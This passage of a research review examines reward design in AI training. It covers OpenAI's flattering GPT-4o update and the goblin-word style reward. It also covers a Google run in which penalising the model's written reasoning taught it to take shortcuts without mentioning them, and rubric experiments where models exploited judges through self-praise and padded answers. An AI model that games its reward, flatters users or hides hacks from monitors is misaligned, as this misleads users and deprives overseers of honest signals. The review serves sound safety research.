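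Two changes to an objective can each look safe alone but reward flattery when combined. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. With either change alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.08, so a team that tests the changes separately will approve both. With both in place, the flattering answer leads by 0.04.

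The main error was giving thumbs-up ratings too much weight. The ratings were also a wrong proxy, because they measure whether somebody liked an answer, and people sometimes like to hear that they are right. But OpenAI describes the ratings as often useful, and they might have done no harm at a small enough weight.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. The update also did well on the other automated tests, but none of those required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it. Afterwards the company said it would let behaviour problems block a release, give more weight to testers' impressions, add tests for flattery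 and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. It has not published a measurement of whether these changes reduce errors.

The second OpenAI case began with a reward for style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

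To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher. The reward was a wrong proxy for the playful language OpenAI wanted, because it gave extra credit for a particular kind of playful word.

The designers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused model-written answers as examples for later training. Removing the reward didn't immediately solve the problem, since GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they noticed the references to goblins at once, and the company added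 an instruction to suppress them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. Such a penalty is reasonable when it depends on the solution. Applied to the notes, it also penalised the model for mentioning a shortcut, so the model could avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it.

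Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

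If those features track the true number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because the quoted passage doesn't include how much hacking rose in the comparison run.

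| Incident | Main error | What the objective rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Wrong weight | Users' approval, too strongly relative to the main signal |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Wrong proxy | Creature words as a sign of playful style |
| Google's training run, 2026 | Misapplied rule | Not mentioning shortcuts, as well as not taking them |

The accounts contain little about what the writers were thinking, so the errors are hard to classify by Reason's scheme. Google calls its error accidental, which suggests a slip or a lapse. The GPT-4o update looks more like a mistake, because OpenAI intended to add the rating signal and misjudged its effect.

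### When the judge gives credit for nothing

In these incidents, the developers had to work backwards from strange behaviour to the objective. Experiments on rubric-based training start with a known rubric and judge, so they can separate two ways the score can go wrong. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be worse.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the model's answers by rubrics. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades were not used for training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of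 medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge agreed on 92% of both.

With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. In medicine with the weak judge, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same result as the smaller one.

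A rise in that share doesn't by itself prove exploitation, because the share also rises when proper learning slows. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 40 new criteria in every period by chance. If the model also learns to meet 60 new criteria properly, the wrong share is 40%. If it later learns only 22 properly per period, the wrong share becomes 65%, although the judge makes no more errors than before. But chance errors wouldn't make the training score keep rising after the panel's score had stopped. The model trained with the weak judge also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

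Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify by cause all 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited an answer with meeting a criterion. In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

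The writer of the rubric is partly responsible for the first group. With a criterion such as "states the dose and how often to take it", the judge may stop reading after the dose. Splitting the criterion in two would make each half easier to check, but the writer should then split the weight between them.

Checking every answer with a panel of three expensive models is impractical in ordinary training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They sampled ten answers per prompt from the model with the rubric in view, then compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the model has absorbed the rubric. Within each run, this measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to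 stop training, but not to detect a bad rubric, because a model that has absorbed a bad rubric also scores well on this measure.

### How quickly a model finds a judge's weakness

A real judge has many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to know which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one weakness at a time. They added 0.5 to a judge's ordinary score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or praise of itself. This is a large bonus, since an ordinary score above 0.5 counted as success. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

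The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It did not do so for blessings in the instruction task or the set format in the health task, perhaps because both were too rare for the model to produce by chance during the run.

| Task and planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
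| Instructions: set format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health: blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health: particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health: self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

For comparison, the untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark. Training without a planted bonus raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4.

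The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that it was more common in successful ones. Within each task, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that happens to accompany good answers spreads along with them, and the model has had many chances to earn the bonus by the time the feature is common. There were only six runs, but if this explanation is right, the weaknesses that a model finds first are hard to spot by reading training samples because they look the most like good work.

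Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. A developer who tested the judge in a 200-step run would have missed it in both tasks.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. The share of answers with the planted feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every case except the set format. The model could produce that format on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so it probably had to learn to write it first, whereas "goblin" is very easy to write.

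### When the answer meets the rubric and is still worse

A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues showed their three-model panel pairs of medical answers, one from before training with the stronger judge and one from after. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Since the judges were the same, most of the difference must come from the rubric.

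Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The researchers then sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that required checking whether a claim was true or whether something was absent carried 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of the others that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

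The gain on the "contains" criteria added about 0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4 points out of 100 to the score. If the trained model had failed every other criterion, it would have lost only about 0.086 × 51.6 = 4.4 points. The rubric therefore rewarded adding almost anything relevant, whether or not it was true.

A language model generated these rubrics, so they don't directly show how people write. But the physicians' rubrics for HealthBench lean the same way, with 76.1% of their weight on presence and 22.5% on correctness or absence. Human writers have good reason to do this, since a physician can list the five things a good answer about chest pain should mention, but can hardly list every false or irrelevant thing an answer might add.

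The panel's preferences without a rubric are also a proxy. The judges rated conciseness as one of five qualities, which may have made them harder on long answers than patients would be. But language models acting as judges often favour long answers, which makes their preference for the shorter ones more convincing. Nobody retrained the model with different weights, so the link between the unbalanced criteria and the decline in quality is a correlation.

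The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much of the decline came from the judge and how much from the rubric. In medicine, the panel's overall rating without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Replacing the judge therefore removed 58% of the decline in medicine and 81% in science. The remaining decline isn't entirely due to the rubric, since the stronger judge still gave some wrong credits, but a developer who switched to the stronger judge and kept the same rubric would still have made the medical answers worse.

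### Why an inaccurate judge can do little harm

Against all this stands a result that seems to contradict it. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with 12 different judges on medical, legal and financial rubrics, and found that inexpensive judges often did about as well as costly ones. One of the best, Gemma 4 26B, cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for one of the three leading models that provided the reference grades. Averaged over all the tests, models trained with Gemma 4 26B came within 1 point out of 100 of the best judge in each test and achieved 95% of the available improvement. (The researchers picked this judge after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse.)

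The usual way to reconcile the two findings is to distinguish random grading errors from systematic ones. Suppose a judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion with probability a, and wrongly rejects a met one with probability b, whatever else the answer contains. If an answer meets a share q of its criteria, and all have equal weight, its expected score is

(1 − b)q + a(1 − q) = a + (1 − a − b)q.

As long as a + b is less than 1, a better answer has a higher expected score. With a and b both at 20%, an answer that meets eight of ten criteria has an expected score of 0.68, and one that meets five has 0.50. The worse answer will score higher in about one comparison in ten, but training averages over many thousands of comparisons, so these errors slow learning without changing which answers are best.

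Another judge might grade perfectly unless an answer ends with self-praise, in which case it credits four criteria that the answer doesn't meet. If 1% of answers do this before training, the judge is wrong on only 0.4% of its decisions. But an answer that meets five criteria and ends with self-praise scores 0.9, while an answer that meets eight without self-praise scores 0.8. Training therefore makes self-praise more common, until the judge is wrong on 40% of its decisions. The random judge is a much safer choice, even though a test before training would have found it 80% accurate and this one 99.6% accurate.

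It also matters which answers the judge gets wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a standard form of training that multiplies the probability of an answer with score r by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). A smaller β lets training move the model further from its original behaviour. Here, an answer's quality is the share of the original model's answers that it beats. With perfect scores and β = 0.1, the formula gives the trained model an average quality of 0.90. If the scores rank the worse half of the answers in reverse order, the average is still 0.90. If they rank the better half in reverse, it drops to 0.60. Errors among low-scoring answers hardly matter because the trained model rarely writes those answers.

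Spot-checking a judge on ordinary answers may reveal little about its safety. The dangerous errors are among the answers it scores very highly, and there may be almost none of those to check before training.

### Does the explanation fit the data?

Direct evidence supports the half of the explanation that concerns random errors. Plesner and colleagues describe an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that randomly flipped the results of coding tests. Flipping up to 20% of them lowered performance by only about 1 point. Other researchers found that one family of models could learn even from completely random rewards, but follow-up work traced this to a quirk of the training algorithm and to test material that had leaked into the models' earlier training. The planted bonuses in the study by Wang and colleagues support the other half of the explanation.

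The 12 judges are a harder test, because nobody controlled their errors. Plesner and colleagues did not examine which errors affected training, or whether the models exploited any. Their tables still allow a partial check. These are the results for the hard medical questions and the largest trained model, which had 8 billion parameters and scored 0.16 before training:

| Judge | Agreement with reference grades | Score after training |
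|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 |
| Ministral 14B | 72% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 |

Except for Qwen3 8B, the results match the pattern that random errors would produce. Qwen3 Next 80B's agreement is 20 percentage points lower than the first judge's, but the model still gets 72% of the improvement. The six judges missing from the table also fit the pattern, with scores between 0.27 and 0.32.

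Qwen3 8B is the exception. It and Gemma 4 26B both score 0.76 on F1, which combines the share of a judge's credits that are correct with the share of deserved credits it gives. Yet the trained model's score doubled with one judge and halved with the other, so a developer can't tell from overall agreement which judge is safe. Qwen3 8B may have made systematic errors that the model exploited.

The training logs don't support that conclusion. When a model exploits a judge, its training score normally climbs, often as its answers grow longer. Here, training went poorly or collapsed, and answer length grew little or slowly. Plesner and colleagues say the cause is unresolved. Another possible cause is that the judge often failed to answer. In an early screening, it gave no usable verdict on 8.2% of criteria, the highest rate among the 12 judges. This case therefore shows that the type of error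 matters more than the number of errors, but it doesn't show that exploitation caused the poor training.

Bad grading harmed smaller models more. LFM2 24B agreed with the reference grades about as often as a coin toss would, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained under it ended up writing answers about one token long (a word or part of a word). Purely random grades wouldn't favour very short answers, so this judge may have systematically graded them higher, although random updates can also ruin a small model when nothing keeps it near its original behaviour. On the full mix of hard and easier medical questions, seven of the 11 judges tried on the smallest model left it worse than before training. "Good enough" applies mainly to the 8-billion-parameter model, which improved under 11 of the 12 judges.

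The medical runs were also short, at about 100 steps. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with the weak judge was still improving on HealthBench at step 100 and began to decline only after step 200. Four of the six planted weaknesses took more than 100 steps to show. Steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, but a weak judge that looks good enough after a short run may not after a longer one. Still, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since training with Mahmoud's weak judge also improved the model's HealthBench score, and three quarters of that gain remained at step 450.

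Under every judge, answers in the legal and financial tasks grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token maximum, one sign of a systematic preference. By the end of training, between 35% and 96% of these answers were cut off. Plesner and colleagues can't say whether the extra length was useful. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growth in their experiment, along with more false claims and lower quality.

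The cheap-judge study couldn't have detected that kind of decline, because the reference models graded the trained model's answers with the same rubrics the cheap judges had used in training. If a rubric gives credit for every relevant claim but rarely requires checking whether it is true, a longer and less accurate answer scores well with both cheap and expensive judges.

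## Which aids help a person check a reward function before training?

A check on an objective needs independent information about what people want. The cheap-judge study had none, so it could not catch a faulty rubric. For a reward function, this information can be a person's opinion of a few recorded trajectories, which is much easier to give than a formula. Designers rarely make this check. Only two of the 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed had scored example trajectories.

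The trajectory alignment coefficient turns such opinions into a score between −1 and 1. In two small experiments, practitioners were better at choosing between finished reward functions and at tuning one when they had this score. The tuning experiment seems to be the only one in which an aid led people to write better reward functions.

### Comparing two rankings

A person looks at pairs of trajectories and picks the one they prefer in each pair. The designer then computes the return of every trajectory, which ranks the same pairs. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree, using a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties (τ-b):

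score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs with equal returns where the person has a preference, and Y counts the pairs that the person considers equal but whose returns differ. With 15 pairs, 12 agreements, 3 disagreements and no ties, the score is

(12 − 3) / √(15 × 15) = 0.6.

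If the returns in those last three pairs were equal instead of in the wrong order, the score would be 12/√(15 × 12), or about 0.89.

People can also compare gambles. In Knox's driving example, arriving has a return of 10, parking 0 and crashing −50, which is the order most people would choose. With only those three outcomes, the score is 1. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, which introduced the coefficient, adds a policy that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than parking's 0, though most people would rather park. The reward function now ranks one of the six pairs differently from most people, so the score falls to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Comparing only the original three outcomes would not have shown that the crash penalty is too small.

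Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the score. Neither does potential-based shaping in a task that never ends, as long as all trajectories start from the same state.

### Which trajectories to compare

Ranking trajectories takes time, so *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tests how few are enough. The researchers scored 54 reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty game using 1,200 trajectories, then again using smaller samples. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from all 1,200, so the two sets put about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order. With 25 trajectories, the correlation was 0.93.

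A small sample can therefore substitute for a larger one of the same kind, but both can lack the behaviour that a flawed reward function favours most. According to the paper's appendix, the trajectories came from agents partly trained on the true goal, and such agents may never behave that way.

The boat race shows that a reward function can score 1 and still be faulty. Suppose the designer has three recordings. The boat goes straight to the finish in one (a return of 10), does one lap of the buoys and drifts away in another (1), and drifts from the start in the last (0). A person would rank them in the same order as their returns, so the score is 1. But at γ = 0.95, the best policy is to circle the buoys forever, for a return of 20. Even a recording of ten laps without a finish wouldn't expose the fault, because its return is only about 8, less than the 10 for finishing. A recording of 20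 laps would, because its return is 12.8.

The designer could describe such a run without recording it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a way to learn a reward function from comparisons between imagined trajectories. These consist only of totals, such as the number of critical cases during a pandemic and the severity of the lockdown. A designer could also use imagined trajectories to check a reward function, and could write one such as "fifty laps, no finish" in a few seconds. Some imagined trajectories are physically impossible, and in the experiments a known reward function or a language model made the comparisons, so it isn't clear how well people would judge them.

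People can also misjudge real recordings. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors watched videos of trained robots and rated how well each completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's own scores at 0.78 for one group of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 for patient-care tasks and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One robot scored well on the benchmark for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. Anyone who ranks such videos needs to see the force as well, because some of what matters isn't visible on video.

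### Choosing between two reward functions

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* describes a user study in which 11 practitioners received a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories from Hungry Thirsty, with videos. They then chose between two reward functions, four times under each of three conditions. One condition showed only the reward functions, another added each function's score, and the third added both the scores and a plot of where the rankings differed. Participants could look back at the expert's ranking throughout.

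| | Reward functions only | With scores | With scores and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better function | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time (seconds) | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The paper reports a 41% rise in success, a relative increase equal to about 28 percentage points. It also reports that workload fell by a factor of 1.5 and that 82% of participants preferred having the score. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and they do not include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

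The expert's ranking came from a formula, the number of steps without hunger. The researchers used the same measure to decide which reward function was better, so the score nearly gave away the right answer. A participant could do well by choosing the higher score without thinking about the reward functions. The study therefore shows that people will follow a good score, and that in this game the score predicts what agents will learn.

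The choices were also less subtle than they may have seemed. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function averaged fewer than two of 200 steps without hunger, while agents trained on the better one averaged between 30 and 52. All 11 of those worse functions, and none of the better ones, gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the fault that participant P23 had described in the earlier study. Anyone who always picked the function with the lower reward for that state would have chosen correctly in all 12 pairs.

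This makes the 65% unaided result more striking, because a single number was enough to find the answer. It also means a one-line warning about that state might have helped as much as the score, but the study did not test this. The study also does not show whether the score helps when two reward functions are nearly equally good.

### Tuning eight weights

The Lunar Lander experiment by Muslimani and colleagues is a better test, because its 11 practitioners had to set the weights themselves. Six of them, chosen at random, could see the score change whenever they adjusted a weight. The other five had the same clips, preferences and returns and could have counted the agreements by hand, so the experiment tests whether counting them automatically helps.

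Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of test flights for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Workload was about 30% lower with the score, but tuning was still laborious, averaging 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it.

The individual results are more informative than the averages:

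| Final score | Saw the score while tuning? | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

All four reward functions with scores of 0.61 or less failed completely. Above that, landing rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A low score is therefore a useful warning, but a fairly high one doesn't mean the reward function is ready for training. The τ-b correlation between the scores and landing rates themselves is 0.51.

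The participant with a score of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward is close to the goal itself, but an untrained lander seldom lands safely, so the participant's agents probably had little reward to learn from. A reward function can rank behaviour correctly, which is what the coefficient measures, and still be hard to learn from.

The participant with a score of 0.42 rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, an error that also occurred in the group without the score. This participant stopped after 16 adjustments. The low score indicated a problem, but not which of the eight weights to change.

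### How strong is the evidence?

The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from the score. An exact two-sided test on the published landing rates gives about 0.09. If one more person in the group without the score had succeeded, the one-sided result would not have been significant either. The group with the score also reported slightly more experience of reward design (5.8 out of 7 versus 5.0). The result is encouraging, but with six people in one group and five in the other, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

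The expert, one of the authors, judged 148 pairs from video alone. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, chosen at random. Some pairs showed two failures, such as a quick crash and a slow one, and the coefficient gives such a pair the same weight as one that compares a landing with a crash. A person can therefore raise their score by agreeing with the expert about which of two failures is better.

Fifteen pairs are also too few to test eight weights thoroughly. Even if the expert had chosen the preferred clip in each pair by tossing a coin, there would be about a 60% chance that some choice of weights matched all 15 preferences, provided the eight quantities in the reward vary freely from clip to clip. This follows from a theorem by Thomas Cover on how many ways a plane can divide a set of points. A perfect score on 15 pairs could therefore mean very little after dozens of adjustments.

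The usual remedy is to tune on some pairs and check the result on others. Muslimani and colleagues had enough labelled pairs to do this. They apparently used all 148 to compute the scores in the table. Scores from 15 pairs without ties would be multiples of 1/15, and the scores in the table are not. If so, most of the 148 pairs were new to the participants, whose scores during tuning may have been higher.

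### Distances from a known reward function

Researchers can also compare two reward functions directly. The best-known method, EPIC, comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). It first converts both functions to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between their rewards over a sample of steps and converts this to a distance:

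distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 when the rewards match apart from shaping and scale, about 0.71 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they are opposites. A person can compute it without training an agent or ranking trajectories. In the paper's experiments, the distance between a learned reward function and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned one would do, even in new environments.

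*STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC's mathematical guarantee is weaker than it looks. A small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose, but that limit depends on the overall size of the rewards. EPIC doesn't limit the share of the achievable return at risk, which a designer needs to know. Two reward functions can also have a positive EPIC distance even when they rank every policy identically, so a positive distance doesn't prove that anything is wrong. *STARC* proposes a family of distances with stronger guarantees, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts the approach to samples that cover few of the possible steps.

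All these methods compare a reward function with the true one, which is what the designer is trying to write. They are therefore mainly useful for testing methods of reward design on problems where researchers already know the true reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the trajectory alignment coefficient this way, with a known reward function instead of a person to rank 500 trajectories. When the goal is easy to write but hard to learn from, such as a reward only for landing, a designer could also use a distance to measure how far a version with extra rewards has moved from that goal.

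Even a reward function that researchers treat as true may be flawed. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 trained humanoid policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards. A new reward function at distance 0 from such a benchmark could have the same loopholes.

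### Explaining what a reward function favours

Other aids are meant to help people understand a reward function. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many kinds of explanation in experiments with people. People understood reward functions with more features less well and found the task harder. Showing people the reward information directly helped them understand both simple and complex functions, but showing all or nearly all of it increased their workload. Summaries that grouped features into broader ones helped more than the other indirect explanations and were less tiring when the function was complex.

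Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, also developed four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward function matches an agent's. A statistical analysis of the answers found two separate components: whether the person and the agent give similar weight to the same features, and whether they would behave similarly. One designer, P23, knew all four numbers in their own reward function but didn't know what behaviour those numbers favoured. An explanation that only lists the weights wouldn't help a designer like this.

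Displays of behaviour could help more, but most require a trained agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested two displays on 124 non-experts. One highlighted the parts of a game that the agent's decision depended on, and the other used bars to show the agent's expected reward of each type. Only people who saw both displays understood the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. For the circling boat, the bars would show plenty of expected reward from laps and none from finishing. But the designer would see this only after training the agent, and the written function should be checked before then.

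Understanding reward functions better may not help people write them. In the studies by Rani and colleagues, people were far better at reading reward functions than at writing them, and the explanation studies measured reading.

Studies of tools for setting up rewards mostly report how people felt. *AutoDOViz* (2023) displays each part of a reward function separately. Eleven of its 13 test users strongly agreed that knowing how the parts behaved made them more comfortable about using an agent in production. *MyoInteract* (2026) has sliders for the weights and a plot of the reward. Twelve people, most of them new to reinforcement learning, found it fairly easy to use, though one asked for a way to connect the numbers to the agent's behaviour. Comfort and ease may encourage people to use a tool, but a display that only makes designers more comfortable could do harm, since spreadsheet writers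 were confident about sheets with many errors.

One display did improve trained agents. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten experts give feedback for 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. One showed two behaviours at a time, and the other let the experts explore and compare groups of behaviours. Agents trained on the feedback earned an average true reward of 648 with the pairwise interface and 1,043 with the group interface. The participants judged behaviour and the system learned the reward, so the result doesn't show that the display would help someone who writes the reward's weights by hand.

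### Pointing to the neglected feature

The coefficient is one number for the whole reward function. A more specific message might help a designer find the fault. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested this with 12 people who used demonstrations to teach a robot arm to carry a mug. The robot had to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and people. Earlier demonstrations had neglected one of these features. Before each participant gave new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about.

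When the robot named the feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when participants watched the robot first. All the participants had been told what mattered, so the message worked by directing their attention, which watching the robot didn't do. The improvement was small, and part of it may have come from the learning method, which gave the named feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. The robot also always named the right feature, which a real system would first have to identify.

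Muslimani and colleagues suggest developing a version of the coefficient that shows which parts of a reward function are misaligned. Designers can already approximate this roughly, without any training, by setting each weight to zero in turn and recomputing the score. For example, if setting the distance weight to zero raises the score, that weight probably has the wrong sign or is too large.

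## Does it help to let the machine infer the intent or write the reward?

Researchers have had algorithms infer what the designer meant and language models write the reward code. The best evidence of a benefit comes from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), in which people wrote a separate reward for each situation and an algorithm combined them. This took people about half as long as writing a single reward to cover every situation, and the robot behaved more as intended in new situations. Language models can now write rewards that work as well as expert-written ones on many benchmark tasks, but a person still has to supply the score used to choose the best reward.

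### Reading a reward as evidence

The algorithm builds on inverse reward design, the proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to treat a written reward as evidence about the intended one. In their main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot then comes across lava, which the designer didn't anticipate and the reward doesn't cover.

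The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | intent) ∝ exp(β × value of the resulting behaviour under that intent).

A larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each intent, given the reward the designer wrote.

Suppose the designer pictured a single map, on which the robot can cross 6 squares of dirt or 4 squares of grass. They wrote −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass, so lava counts as 0 by default. The robot takes the dirt route, for −6 instead of −12. The designer could have had any of these four intents, which are equally likely at the start:

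| Possible intent | Dirt route | Grass route | Probability given the written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written, and lava is harmless | −6 | −12 | 32% |
| As written, but lava costs 100 | −6 | −12 | 32% |
| As written, but lava is worth 100 | −6 | −12 | 32% |
| Grass is as good as dirt, and lava is harmless | −6 | −4 | 4% |

The last column assumes that β is 1 and that half of the rewards the designer could have written lead to each route. The probability that the designer writes a reward leading to the dirt route is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 99.8%, under any of the first three intents, and e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 12%, under the fourth. The written reward is therefore good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava, because the map had no lava.

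On a new map, the direct route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses nine squares of dirt. Under the written reward, the direct route scores −4 and the detour −9, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava. A robot that averages over the four intents does the same, because the possible gain from lava cancels the possible loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot compare each route's worst case. The direct route could be worth −104, while the detour is worth −9 under every intent, so the robot takes the detour.

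In the paper's simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The method did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier's labels for each square (dirt, grass or target). Those labels aren't a weighted sum of the sensor readings, which made it harder to infer a reward that matched the designer's.

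This caution would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold that the designer hadn't pictured. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will eventually need to ask the designer about such cases.

No people wrote rewards in these simulations. Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works in the situations the designer had in mind, which may not be true of real designers. Many of the Hungry Thirsty experts submitted reward functions that failed in layouts their instructions had described. The method would treat P23's reward function as evidence that P23 wanted the agent to stand at the water and never eat. It can protect against a situation the designer forgot, but it can't correct a reward the designer miscalculated for a situation they remembered.

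### One reward for each situation

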